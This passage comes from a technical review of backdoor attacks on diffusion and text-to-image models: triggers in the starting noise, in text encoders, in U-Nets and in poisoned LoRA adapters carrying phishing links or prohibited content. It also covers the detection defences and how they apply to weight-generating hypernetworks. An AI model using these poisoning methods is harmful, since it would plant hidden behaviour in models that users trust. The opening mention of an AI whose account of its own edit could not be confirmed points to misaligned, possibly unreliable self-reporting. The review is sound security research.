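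A compromised editor would also leave more evidence than a compromised hypernetwork. The user has the original weights, can see which ones changed, and may also have a written record of the editor's work. A hypernetwork such as Text-to-LoRA produces its adapter in one pass, with no intermediate text to read. But a written record may not be enough to establish how an edit works. GPT-5.6 Sol left an account of how its edit to a Qwen model was supposed to work, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm from it that the edit worked that way.

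## Diffusion models with a trigger in the starting noise

Because Tina starts from random noise as well as a description, an attacker could put a trigger in either. Two studies of image generators put the trigger in the noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented an attack called BadDiffusion, and *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) presented another. Both groups describe their work as the first of its kind on diffusion models.

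Unlike the best-known diffusion models, the ones in these experiments take no text prompt. They turn random noise into pictures that resemble their training data, and the attacker adds the trigger to that noise. The results are therefore evidence about what hidden behavior a diffusion model can contain, but not about triggers in a description.

### Two ways of altering the noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with noise. If $x_0$ is a training picture and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

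$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls almost to 0 by the last step, $T$, which is often 1,000. By then almost nothing of the picture remains, and $x_T$ is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To make a new picture, the user draws fresh noise, and the network removes a little of it at each step from $T$ back to 1.

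BadDiffusion trains the network on a second process as well. This one starts from the attacker's target picture, $y$, and ends in noise centred on a triggered picture, $r$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The picture $r$ is an ordinary training picture with the trigger pasted on, such as a grey square or a pair of glasses. Suppose one pixel has the value −0.4 in the target and 0.8 in the triggered picture. The mean of its noisy values starts at −0.4, reaches 0.2 when $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} = 0.5$, and ends close to 0.8. Reversing the process takes the pixel from its value in the triggered picture to its value in the target.

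On these poisoned examples, the network has to output $\epsilon$ plus a multiple of $r$. With $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t / \bar\alpha_{t-1}$, the multiple in Chou and colleagues' training formula simplifies to

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

which is about one half at the noisiest step. To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise and runs the usual procedure.

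Chen and colleagues shrink the noise as well as shifting it. Their second process is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\mu + \gamma\epsilon), \qquad \mu = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

Here $x_0$ is a target picture, $\delta$ is the trigger and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The process ends in $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \gamma^2 I)$, a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ is a faint copy of the trigger. In the main experiments $\gamma$ was 0.6, so the starting noise was 40% a picture of Hello Kitty and 60% random. When the trigger was a white patch in one corner, the attack reduced the noise only inside the patch.

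TrojDiff's network has to predict only $\epsilon$, with no added multiple of the trigger. The attacker's generation procedure accounts for $\mu$ and $\gamma$ at every step, so the attacker must control that procedure as well as the noise. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, however, the user runs the ordinary procedure, so their success rates do not show what the triggered noise would do in the user's own program.

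One network can learn to reverse both processes because its input usually shows which one it has to reverse. Chou and colleagues mostly used 14×14-pixel triggers on 32×32-pixel images. With three colour values per pixel, such a trigger covers 588 of the image's 3,072 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises each of them by 0.5. A single raised number is weak evidence of the trigger, since ordinary noise exceeds 0.5 about 31% of the time. But the average of all 588 has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{588} \approx 0.04$ in ordinary noise, so an average of 0.5 is about 12 standard deviations above zero, the mean of that noise.

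Weaker triggers worked less well, as expected from this reasoning. Chou and colleagues used a picture of a hat as the target and scored how closely the outputs resembled it, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.94 when the trigger was a grey square 18 pixels wide and 0.03 when the square was 4 pixels wide, though a stop-sign trigger showed no clear pattern. When Chen and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 0.9, which left only 10% of the trigger in the noise, the success rate for one kind of target fell to between 79% and 83%.

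The same arithmetic explains why ordinary testing would miss the backdoor. The chance that random noise has a patch average of 0.5 or more is below 1 in $10^{33}$, so a tester would almost certainly never hit the trigger, however many pictures they could practically generate.

### What the backdoored models produced

Chou and colleagues took a public model trained on CIFAR-10, poisoned part of the training data and trained the model for another 50 passes through the data. The table gives their results for the grey-square trigger and the hat target. The Fréchet inception distance measures picture quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. The target error is the average squared difference between the hat and the pictures generated from triggered noise.

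| Share of training data poisoned | Picture quality without the trigger | Target error with the trigger | Resemblance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

They conclude that poisoning 5% of the data is enough in most settings, but their figures are less favourable. An error of 0.158 would mean that only about a third of the outputs were the hat, if every output were either the hat or an unrelated picture. Resemblance at 5% ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 across ten combinations of trigger and target. The backdoor became reliable at 10% and almost exact at 20%. Poisoning 5% did work when they trained a model from scratch, with an error of about 0.000003, but that took 400 passes, and the quality of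 ordinary pictures was worse, at 18.01.

A buyer who compared quality scores would have preferred most of the backdoored models to the original. It is unclear why they scored better. As a control, Chou and colleagues trained the original for another 50 passes on clean data and report a score of about 28.59. They call this an improvement, but it is worse than the original's 14.83, so there is probably a mistake.

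The attack also worked on 256×256-pixel images of faces, where starting noise containing a pair of glasses produced a picture of a cat. With half the training data poisoned, the error between the output and the target picture was 0.00002, and the quality score for ordinary pictures improved from 8.43 to 7.51 (lower is better).

Chen and colleagues made triggered models draw three kinds of target. The simplest was a single fixed picture, Mickey Mouse. The other two were classes of varied pictures. One was a class that the model could already draw, which was horses for CIFAR-10 and, for the celebrity portraits of CelebA, smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths. The other was handwritten eights, a class outside the training data. The table gives the share of triggered outputs that a separate classifier assigned to the target class or, for Mickey Mouse, the mean squared error.

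| Target | CIFAR-10, Hello Kitty trigger | CIFAR-10, patch trigger | CelebA, Hello Kitty trigger | CelebA, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class the model already drew | 90.1% | 79.3% | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| Handwritten eights | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00027 |

With DDIM, a faster generation method, the success rate for handwritten eights fell below 98% in one case, to 97.6%. The figures also depend on the classifier that labelled the pictures. It recognised only 89.6% of real test portraits from the CelebA target class, so a rate of 96.9% means the generated faces were easier to classify than real ones.

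The backdoor did little harm to the quality of ordinary pictures. With the Hello Kitty trigger and the class of smiling faces, the CelebA model had a quality score of 5.44, compared with 5.88 for a model given the same amount of extra training on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 4.74 and 4.60.

The backdoor appeared quite suddenly during training. In the test with horses and DDIM, the attack's success rate was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000. Someone who checked an early copy of the model could have found no backdoor even if they knew the trigger.

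### From pictures to weights

None of these studies generated weights, so applying their results to a generator like Tina is an inference. The mathematics allows it, because a diffusion model processes a list of numbers and neither formula requires them to be pixels. The sizes are also comparable, with 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and about 5,000 in Tina's smallest networks. A 256-by-256-pixel face image has 196,608 numbers, though a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B has about 17 times as many.

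The trigger would be in the noise from which the generator starts. Programs usually compute this noise from a single number called the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. An attacker who could choose the seed would almost certainly find none that produces a shift as large as the one in the patch example, because a 64-bit seed has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, far fewer than $10^{33}$. The attacker would have to alter the noise directly, or train the generator to respond to the exact noise that one seed produces. Neither group tried that.

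In a weight generator, a fixed target picture corresponds to one fixed compromised network, which the generator would output regardless of the task description. A user who asked Tina for a classifier of telephones and rabbits and received one for ships and horses would notice at once, so a fixed network would be useful only to an attacker who knew the task in advance.

In a weight generator, a target class corresponds to a family of compromised networks. The generator could still produce a different classifier for each description, but all of them would share an input trigger. The closest analogy is TrojDiff's portraits, in which the faces varied but belonged to one class. Tina would also have to match the classifier to the description, whereas TrojDiff's model had no description to follow.

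The starting noise also needs some randomness to produce a varied family of pictures. When Chen and colleagues made the white patch completely uniform, an abnormal grey patch appeared in the finished pictures, and the share of generated handwritten eights that fell within the range of real ones dropped from 75.3% to 40.1% on CIFAR-10. Leaving 10% noise in the patch was enough to avoid this.

Weights also have symmetries that pictures lack. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, where one computes $\max(0, x_1)$ and is multiplied by 3, and the other computes $\max(0, x_2)$ and is multiplied by −2. Swapping the units changes the list of weights but not the output, which is 3 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. If a generator averages the two equivalent lists, it gets a different network, in which both units compute $\max(0, (x_1+x_2)/2)$ with a multiplier of 0.5, and the output for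 the same input is 0.5. A layer with 16 interchangeable units has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings.

This would not hinder an attacker who wanted one fixed network, because the generator would only have to copy one list of numbers. But a family of networks could be harder to learn if its members used different orderings. Tina's developers mostly avoided this difficulty by fine-tuning all their classifiers from the same general model, and an attacker could prepare compromised classifiers the same way.

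Small errors could also matter more in weights than in images. The largest Mickey Mouse error in the table, 0.00027, means a typical pixel was wrong by about 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, which few people would see. If a developer scaled a network's weights so that a typical one was 0.5, the same error would be about 3% of that weight. Such errors might cancel out or build up from layer to layer, and someone would have to run the network to find out.

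Tina's results suggest that diffusion can generate small sets of weights accurately enough. A backdoor may even tolerate more error than ordinary accuracy does. In the earlier toy classifier, $w_3$ was −2, but any value below −1 would also have let the fraudulent payment through.

The attacker's most serious obstacle is that users normally draw the starting noise themselves. A company that generates networks on its own servers could supply triggered noise, but it could just as easily leave the generator alone and send the customer a compromised network. A noise trigger is therefore useful mainly when the attacker controls the noise but cannot replace the finished weights. A description trigger is useful in far more situations, because the victim can supply it without the attacker's help.

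### Clipping and neuron pruning

Chou and colleagues found one defence, clipping, by accident. At every step of generation, the network's prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. They replaced any value in this estimate above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1, since real pixels always lie in that range.

With the grey square as the trigger, the hat as the target and 20% of the data poisoned, clipping raised the target error from 0.00001 to 0.109 and barely changed ordinary picture quality. The error was less than half of the original model's 0.241, so the trigger may still have had some effect. Chou and colleagues suspect that clipping weakens the trigger and returns generation to normal, but they expect more advanced attacks to withstand it.

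Unlike pixel values, weights have no natural limits. A developer could base each layer's limits on the smallest and largest weights in that layer across the training networks. Tight limits could damage a sound network that depends on a few unusually large weights, while loose limits might leave the trigger intact. Someone would have to test different limits on a backdoored weight generator to know whether any of them work.

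Changing the generation method also weakened BadDiffusion. For one stop-sign trigger with 10% of the data poisoned, switching to DDIM raised the target error from 0.009 to 0.128, close to the clean model's 0.148. An operator of a weight generator could easily try the same change, but a later attack, VillanDiffusion, works with several generation methods.

Chou and colleagues also tried adversarial neuron pruning, a technique from classifier research that perturbs a network's weights in the hope that a backdoored model will collapse into producing its target. The results were unstable. For a model with 5% of its data poisoned, the error in the recovered target fell to 0.030 after three rounds but rose to 0.106 after five, when the recovered picture was black. Doubling the learning rate made the error rise from the start. A real investigator would not know the target, so could not tell when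 to stop.

Bad outputs would also be harder for an investigator to recognize from a weight generator than from an image model. A picture of a hat from a model that should draw animals is obviously wrong, but a compromised network looks like any other long list of numbers. The investigator would have to run each candidate network on test data and, if it also needed an input trigger, find that trigger too.

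### Recovering the trigger from the model

Trigger inversion works from the other end, by searching for starting noise that makes the model behave strangely. In 2024, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, proposed a method that covers BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion with one formula. On triggered noise, a backdoored network $F$ outputs roughly

$$F(x_t) \approx \epsilon + d(t)\,r$$

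where $r$ is the trigger and $d(t)$ is a multiple that depends on the attack. An investigator knows neither. If they add the same candidate trigger to two random draws, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and subtract each draw from the network's output, the results should be equal, because both contain the same $d(t)\,r$. The search looks for a trigger that makes them as equal as possible. It also rewards larger triggers so that it does not settle on no trigger at all.

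The search has two stages because the investigator knows neither the trigger nor the target picture. Near the last step, the target has almost no effect on $x_t$, so the method can use random noise in its place to find a rough trigger. With this trigger, it generates a likely target in ten quick steps, then uses that target to refine the trigger.

The search returns a candidate trigger whether or not the model has a backdoor. For clean models, the candidate tends to be close to zero. Mo and colleagues therefore measure how much noise with the candidate trigger differs from ordinary noise. A large average difference suggests a trigger spread over the whole picture, while a difference that varies greatly across the picture suggests a patch. In their main test, the method correctly classified all 100 clean models and all 120 backdoored ones. The search took 11 to 24 minutes per model, compared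 with 30 to 54 hours to train one.

An operator who has recovered the trigger can also check each draw of noise before using it, by calculating whether it more likely came from the ordinary distribution or the triggered one. This check took less than 0.003 seconds per draw and made no errors in the tests. The patch example suggests that it works so well because the two kinds of noise barely overlap.

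TERD did less well in later tests. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) uses the fact that a backdoored network removes part of the trigger at every step. For BadDiffusion, the formula for $\lambda_t$ gives the amount removed. An investigator who cannot calculate this amount can copy the suspect model, insert a trigger of their own into the copy and measure how much of it the copy removes at each step. PureDiffusion then searches for the trigger that best explains the suspect model's outputs over several steps. An older defence, Elijah, uses only the first step and assumes a multiple of 0.5, which is about right for BadDiffusion.

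The first version of PureDiffusion covered only BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10. With a warning sign as the trigger and the hat as the target, the trigger PureDiffusion recovered produced the hat in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 18.75% for the one Elijah recovered. All the success rates in that comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, so each was probably measured on only about 16 images. Some recovered triggers differed greatly from the originals but worked as well or better. A defender therefore does not need to find the exact trigger, but an attacker could use the same search to strengthen one.

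In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) extended the method to all three attacks and tested it on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The simple triggers, such as grey boxes, came from the original attack papers. The harder ones included warning signs and larger stop signs. The table gives the percentage of models each method classified correctly.

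| Attack | TERD, simple triggers | PureDiffusion, simple triggers | TERD, harder triggers | PureDiffusion, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 97.5 | 100 | 41.2 | 95.1 |
| TrojDiff | 95.0 | 100 | 77.0 | 98.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | 91.3 | 100 | 32.6 | 82.7 |

TERD scored 41.2% because it detected only 11.7% of the backdoored models, although it classified every clean model correctly. Labeling every model as backdoored would have scored 66.7%. Both teams tested their own method on triggers they had chosen, and each method did best in its developers' paper. An independent test with new triggers would be more convincing than either perfect score.

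In principle, these searches would also work on weight vectors, because they treat the trigger as a list of numbers and TERD's final check does not depend on which pixels are next to each other. But Tina also takes a description, and a noise trigger might work only with certain descriptions, so an investigator would have to repeat the search for each one. At 11 minutes per search, a thousand descriptions would take nearly eight days on one processor, and the investigator could still miss the ones that work with the trigger.

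TERD also needs example models to set its threshold. One version used 5 clean and 50 backdoored models, and another used 100 clean ones. Investigators can download many clean image generators, but they would probably have to train comparable weight generators themselves. If each took 30 hours, as the quickest of Mo and colleagues' image models did, training 100 would take about four months on one processor.

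PureDiffusion also checks the outputs, flagging a model if pictures from ordinary noise differ from one another at least five times as much as pictures from noise with the recovered trigger. This suits an attack with one fixed target. When Truong and Le gave each backdoored model three targets, the output check detected only 52.5% of these models, while checking the recovered trigger detected 97.1%. A backdoor that produces a large family of compromised networks would probably be even harder to detect by comparing outputs.

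Comparing weights could mislead an investigator even without an attack. A generator without a backdoor may already produce networks with similar weights, as p-diff may do by averaging its training networks. Networks generated from triggered noise could then hardly be five times more alike. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units would also look different while behaving identically. An investigator could instead compare the networks' outputs on the same inputs, but would need to choose inputs that expose the fault.

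Someone who runs the generator on their own computer can defend against this much more simply, by drawing the noise with a program they trust. In the patch example, this would reduce the chance of setting off the backdoor to less than 1 in $10^{33}$. This defence would not help against a trigger in the description, because the user would submit the same description with every new draw.

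## Image models with a trigger in the text prompt

Text-to-image models are the closest published analogue to a weight generator with a description trigger. A hidden feature in the wording of a prompt can change what the model draws. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of public image generators. Its text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, one for each word or part of a word, and a diffusion model called the U-Net uses these vectors to guide how it removes noise. Researchers have put backdoors in the encoder, in the U-Net, and in LoRA adapters that users add to both.

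### Changing only the text encoder

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and left the U-Net unchanged. In one example, they replaced a Latin "o" in a prompt about a boat on a lake with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same but has a different character code. The model drew the singer Rick Astley instead of a boat.

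They started with two identical copies of the encoder. One copy, $E$, stayed fixed, and training adjusted the other, $\tilde E$, to reduce

$$L = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\big(E(w),\, \tilde E(w)\big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\big(E(y),\, \tilde E(v \oplus t)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures how much two encodings differ, $w$ is an ordinary prompt, $v \oplus t$ is a prompt with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $y$ is the prompt whose image the attacker wants. The left-hand term keeps the encodings of ordinary prompts unchanged. The right-hand term makes the encoder give every triggered prompt the encoding of $y$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

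The table shows how the balance affects the result. A similarity of 1 means two encodings point in the same direction. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary photographs that the text encoder classified correctly when paired with CLIP's unaltered image encoder.

| Training | Triggered prompts: similarity to target | Ordinary prompts: similarity to original | Photographs classified correctly |
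|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 69.82 |
| $\beta = 0.001$ | 0.35 | 0.98 | 69.28 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.77 | 0.98 | 69.29 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69.24 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.93 | 0.98 | 69.03 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 0.76 | 0.40 | 8.75 |
| Right-hand term only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 2.21 |

Without the left-hand term, the trigger worked almost perfectly but the encoder was useless for everything else. Including the term kept the encodings of ordinary prompts nearly the same, and the backdoor was still strong over a wide range of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the Fréchet inception distance for pictures from ordinary prompts rose only from 17.05 to 17.54 (lower is better). Pictures from triggered prompts matched the target prompt about as well as a clean model's pictures of that prompt. Adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single processor.

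The penalty used by von Oswald and colleagues protects only a list of known descriptions, and their evidence leaves open whether descriptions outside the list are protected too. Struppek and colleagues trained their encoder on captions from one collection and tested it on 10,000 captions from another. The encoder behaved normally on those too, so protecting a sample of ordinary text can protect text outside the sample. Captions very close to the trigger would be a harder test.

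A single encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, although its encodings of triggered prompts were then farther from their targets. Words also worked as triggers: one encoder added attributes to the word "male", and another replaced politicians' names with other people's.

Struppek and colleagues used the same method to make an encoder ignore words associated with nudity. Prompts about taking a shower could still produce nude pictures, because the change applied only to particular words. A trigger tied to particular words in a task description would miss paraphrases in the same way.

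### The same point of entry in Tina

Tina also encodes task descriptions with a pretrained CLIP encoder, so an attacker could try to backdoor that encoder too. This is an inference, as nobody appears to have tried it on a weight generator. The best support comes from Struppek and colleagues, who put an encoder containing 32 backdoors into an image search system without adapting it. Queries containing a trigger returned pictures close to the attacker's target prompts, which shows that a backdoored encoder can work in a system it was not designed for.

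Suppose a user gives Tina a list of ten classes that begins "telephone, rabbit", and a hidden character makes the encoder treat it as "rabbit, telephone". Tina would produce a working classifier that swaps the two labels. If the correct classifier would have scored 80.6% on every class, this one would score about 64% overall, and the user could find the reason by testing it on a few labelled photographs.

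Struppek and colleagues' attack fails if the image generator can't draw the target, a limit already noted for compromised encoders. The attack would reach Tina only if Tina's developers installed the tampered copy of CLIP, perhaps from a web page that imitates the official one. They could detect the change by comparing the file with the official release.

### Changing the image generator

An attacker who alters the U-Net can teach it to produce outputs that the clean model never would. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou et al., 2023) extends the same group's BadDiffusion method from triggers in the noise to triggers in captions. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a model online, and a user downloads it and uses clean training data to measure the quality of its pictures. The attacker wants the model to score at least as well as a clean one.

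The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack that changes only part of a picture. When a marker is placed before the prompt "A dog is wearing glasses", the model draws a cat wearing glasses. The equivalent attack on a weight generator would make it produce a network that still does most of the requested task but has one fault.

VillanDiffusion adjusts all 1,066 million weights of Stable Diffusion. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only 18 million of them, or 1.7%, in a late stage of the U-Net. Its attack succeeded in at least 99.8% of cases on each of three models. The quality score for ordinary pictures worsened slightly on Stable Diffusion v1.5, from 17.98 to 18.78, and improved on the other two models.

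In a comparison of five triggers, the word "trigger" and the phrase "zebra apple" had success rates of 98.5% and 97.8%, about the same as single characters. Few people would type "zebra apple" by chance, so these results do not show how well an ordinary phrase would work.

### Ordinary phrases as triggers

An attacker who controls some of the text can use an odd trigger, but otherwise the trigger has to be an ordinary phrase. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could insert an odd trigger. Weight generators might be vulnerable to the same attack when another program writes the description, as in vSFT.

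*When LoRA Betrays* measures how hard it is to make a model respond differently to similar prompts, a difficulty it calls "semantic conflict". In its tests, the backdoored model should produce a cat, dog or plane for "a photo of a cool car" but still produce a car for "a photo of a car". Ordinary training on a mixture of correct and poisoned examples produced the attacker's picture only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

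The paper's own attack, MasqLoRA, avoids most of the conflict by changing the encoding of the trigger. Its training adds the term

$$L_{\text{con}} = (1 - s_p)^2 + (1 + s_n)^2$$

where $s_p$ is the similarity between the trigger's encoding and that of the target, such as "cat", and $s_n$ is its similarity to "car". Suppose the trigger starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "car" and 0.6 to "cat". The term is then $0.4^2 + 1.9^2 = 3.77$. If the trigger moves all the way to "cat", and "cat" and "car" have a similarity of 0.6, the term falls to $0 + 1.6^2 = 2.56$. The U-Net then receives something close to an ordinary request for a cat, which it already knows how to draw.

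With this change, the success rate rose to 99.8%, averaged over the three targets. On ordinary prompts, pictures matched the text slightly less well than with a clean adapter, scoring 31.42 against 32.36. When the developers gave the extra term too much weight, prompts for "car" also began to produce cats. Someone testing a weight generator would hope to find this kind of spillover to similar descriptions.

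The reported tests for this trigger compare only two prompts. They do not show whether "a cool house" also produced a cat, or whether "an impressive car" still produced a car, so the range of prompts that activate the trigger is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the 5.4% is due to similar meanings. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary poisoning of adapters with a password-like trigger unrelated to the hidden content, and the success rate was about 1%. They used only 50 training pictures, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that low rank and scarce data may be enough to defeat simple poisoning. A clearer test would train the same adapter on the same pictures twice, once with "cool car" and once with a meaningless string.

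Attackers who could change the base model did better with ordinary training or direct editing. In the comparison that included MasqLoRA, three such attacks succeeded 75.2%, 82.5% and 98.3% of the time. The supplier of a weight generator would be in a similar position to these attackers.

### Poisoned plug-ins

Chen and colleagues' own attack, PoisonLoRA, hides content in adapters that imitate popular ones on sharing sites. Ordinary words that a victim might type trigger two of the four kinds of content. For the other two, the attacker keeps the trigger secret and uses it to generate pictures that the site prohibits. Each range in the table covers five adapters. "False triggering" is the increase in the share of ordinary requests that produced the hidden content, compared with the clean adapter.

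| Hidden content | Trigger | Success rate | False triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | Ordinary word | 86.4–97.8% | 2% |
| Sportswear brand's logo | Ordinary word | 91.2–96.4% | 0–6% |
| Sexual content | Secret string | 84.8–99.2% | 0–6% |
| Violent content | Secret string | 90–100% | 0% |

The logo attack probably avoids much of the conflict in MasqLoRA, because a shirt with a logo is still the "sportswear" the user asked for, while a cat is nothing like the cool car requested in MasqLoRA. The corresponding attack on a weight generator would make it produce a network that performs the requested task normally but also responds to an input trigger. That network's weights might be close to those of the sound network, in which case a small change in wording would require a smaller change in the generator's output.

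The phishing trigger often depended on a second word, the adapter's own activation word, which users include to get the advertised style. For one adapter, the phishing link appeared in 97.8% of pictures when the prompt contained both words but in 10.8% when it contained only the trigger. A tester who tried the trigger without the activation word could easily have missed the backdoor.

False triggering varied with the generation method. On the sharing site Civitai, the logo appeared in 8% to 10% of pictures made without the trigger using three methods, and in 23% and 24% using two others. It always appeared when the prompt contained the trigger. The phishing link never appeared without the trigger. Trying several methods could therefore expose some backdoors in a diffusion-based generator such as Tina, but each of these figures comes from only about 100 pictures.

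Merging adapters did not reliably remove the backdoor. After five successive merges with other adapters, both the phishing link and the logo still appeared in every triggered image. When Chen and colleagues gave a clean adapter 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned one, the phishing attack weakened but still worked in up to 75.2% of cases. This is a reason for caution about systems such as Parametric Skills, which can merge generated adapters into a shared one.

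### Detecting the trigger or the adapter

Defenders can check a model before anyone uses it or check each prompt as it arrives. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) identifies the large number of possible triggers as a major obstacle. The MasqLoRA paper argues that defences that examine prompts are impractical for auditing an adapter because the auditor would have to try too many prompts. Checking prompts as they arrive avoids that search.

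One such defence, T2IShield, examines attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In many backdoored models, a trigger dominates the picture, so the maps for all the words look alike. When Wu and colleagues trained models with the Rickrolling triggers in the usual way, T2IShield's method detected 94% to 97% of the attacks. When they changed only a few blocks of the U-Net, it detected 9% to 11%. The method averages the maps from every block, so the normal maps from unaltered blocks diluted the abnormal ones.

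Wu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and their version of the older attack damaged ordinary pictures far more than Struppek and colleagues reported. Its quality scores were 26 to 32, where higher is worse, compared with 17.54 in the original work. The drop in detection is still striking, but Wu and colleagues' version of the older attack may have been easier to detect than the original.

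To detect triggers that are ordinary phrases, *When LoRA Betrays* proposes measuring the similarity of pairs such as "car" and "cool car" in the base model with and without the adapter. In its example, a clean adapter barely changed the similarity, while the backdoored one sharply reduced it for "cool car". The paper gives no detection rate. An investigator could run the same test on a weight generator's text encoder if they had a trusted copy of the encoder and guessed a suitable pair. The test would miss a backdoor located entirely in the hypernetwork.

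Rewriting the prompt can stop the trigger from working even if nobody identifies it. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PEPPER*, replace each prompt with one that is distant in meaning but should produce a similar picture. They report that a backdoor can also affect words close to the trigger, so a small edit may not be enough. Their method was particularly effective against attacks on the text encoder. It would be harder to apply to task descriptions, because a description far in meaning from "solve arithmetic word problems" would specify a different task. Simple paraphrasing is more likely to preserve the task but may leave the trigger intact.

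*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares detectors on attacks whose triggers include "cool car" and "beautiful cat". It uses 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. This balance is sensible for comparing methods, but real triggers would be much rarer. If a detector were right about 95% of each kind of prompt and one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, it would raise about 500 false alarms for every trigger.

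False alarms were also the main weakness when Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, which classifies adapters by their weights. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. With the best choice of weights, its accuracy was 84%. The reported precision implies that it caught all 50 poisoned adapters but also flagged 16 clean ones. When the poisoned adapters hid a kind of content that was not in its training data, accuracy fell to 78%, with 22 false alarms and no misses.

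Chen and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that the detector is less useful on new targets because it flags too many clean adapters. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that an attacker could probably evade the detector by choosing a new target. The sharing sites Civitai and Liblib did not use even this kind of check, and both accepted poisoned adapters that the researchers uploaded privately. The researchers deleted the adapters after the tests and reported the problem to both companies.

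### Pictures and networks as outputs

Image models and weight-generating networks both turn a short text into a large set of numbers. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, a little under a quarter as many as one of Text-to-LoRA's adapters for Mistral-7B. Developers test both kinds of generator on a sample of texts and report averages, which a rare trigger would hardly affect. In these respects, the image experiments are good evidence that a generator can respond to a few texts in a hidden way and behave almost normally on the rest.

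Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives separate vectors for the words of a prompt, so MasqLoRA can redirect one adjective. Text-to-LoRA instead receives one vector for the whole description, in which a single adjective may make little difference, so narrow triggers could be harder to train into the hypernetwork. T2IShield would not transfer directly either, because it uses maps of how each word influences the output, which Text-to-LoRA doesn't have.

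Pictures tolerate more error than weights do, which also helps an attacker here. Struppek and colleagues' triggered prompts never matched their targets exactly, and some of the resulting pictures kept objects from the original prompt. An attacker who wanted a portrait of Rick Astley could still use one with a lake behind him. Weights halfway between two tasks might perform neither, so an attacker targeting a weight-generating network would need to control the output more precisely.

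Users would probably catch a backdoor in an image model sooner than one in a weight generator, because a wrong picture is easier to notice than wrong weights. The first user who asks for a cool car and gets a cat can report the prompt, and anyone with the same adapter can try it. Research on weight generators would also be slower. For each of MasqLoRA's three targets, its developers had an AI model classify 5,000 triggered pictures. Testing 5,000 generated adapters with 1,000 questions each would require checking five million answers.

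A picture is also finished when it reaches the user, but a generated network then processes new data, which may contain an input trigger. No experiment on pictures includes this second stage, so even a 99.8% success rate for "cool car" does not show whether a phrase could make a weight generator produce a network that has its own working backdoor.

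## Finding a backdoor by reading or probing the weights

An investigator who has a network's weights can calculate statistics from them without running the network, or run the network on inputs that might trigger a backdoor. Researchers have tested both methods on finished classifiers, adapters and language models. Weight generators are harder to check because they can produce a different network for every task description.

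### Traces in a single network

A backdoor can leave a trace in the last layer of an image classifier. This layer has a row of weights for each class, which turns the features of a picture into a score for that class. As Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, point out, the poisoned training pictures come from every class but all carry the target class's label. Training therefore makes the target's row respond to features from every class, which raises its average weight. Their test looks for a row whose average stands apart:

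$$Q = \frac{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{second}}}{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{smallest}}}$$

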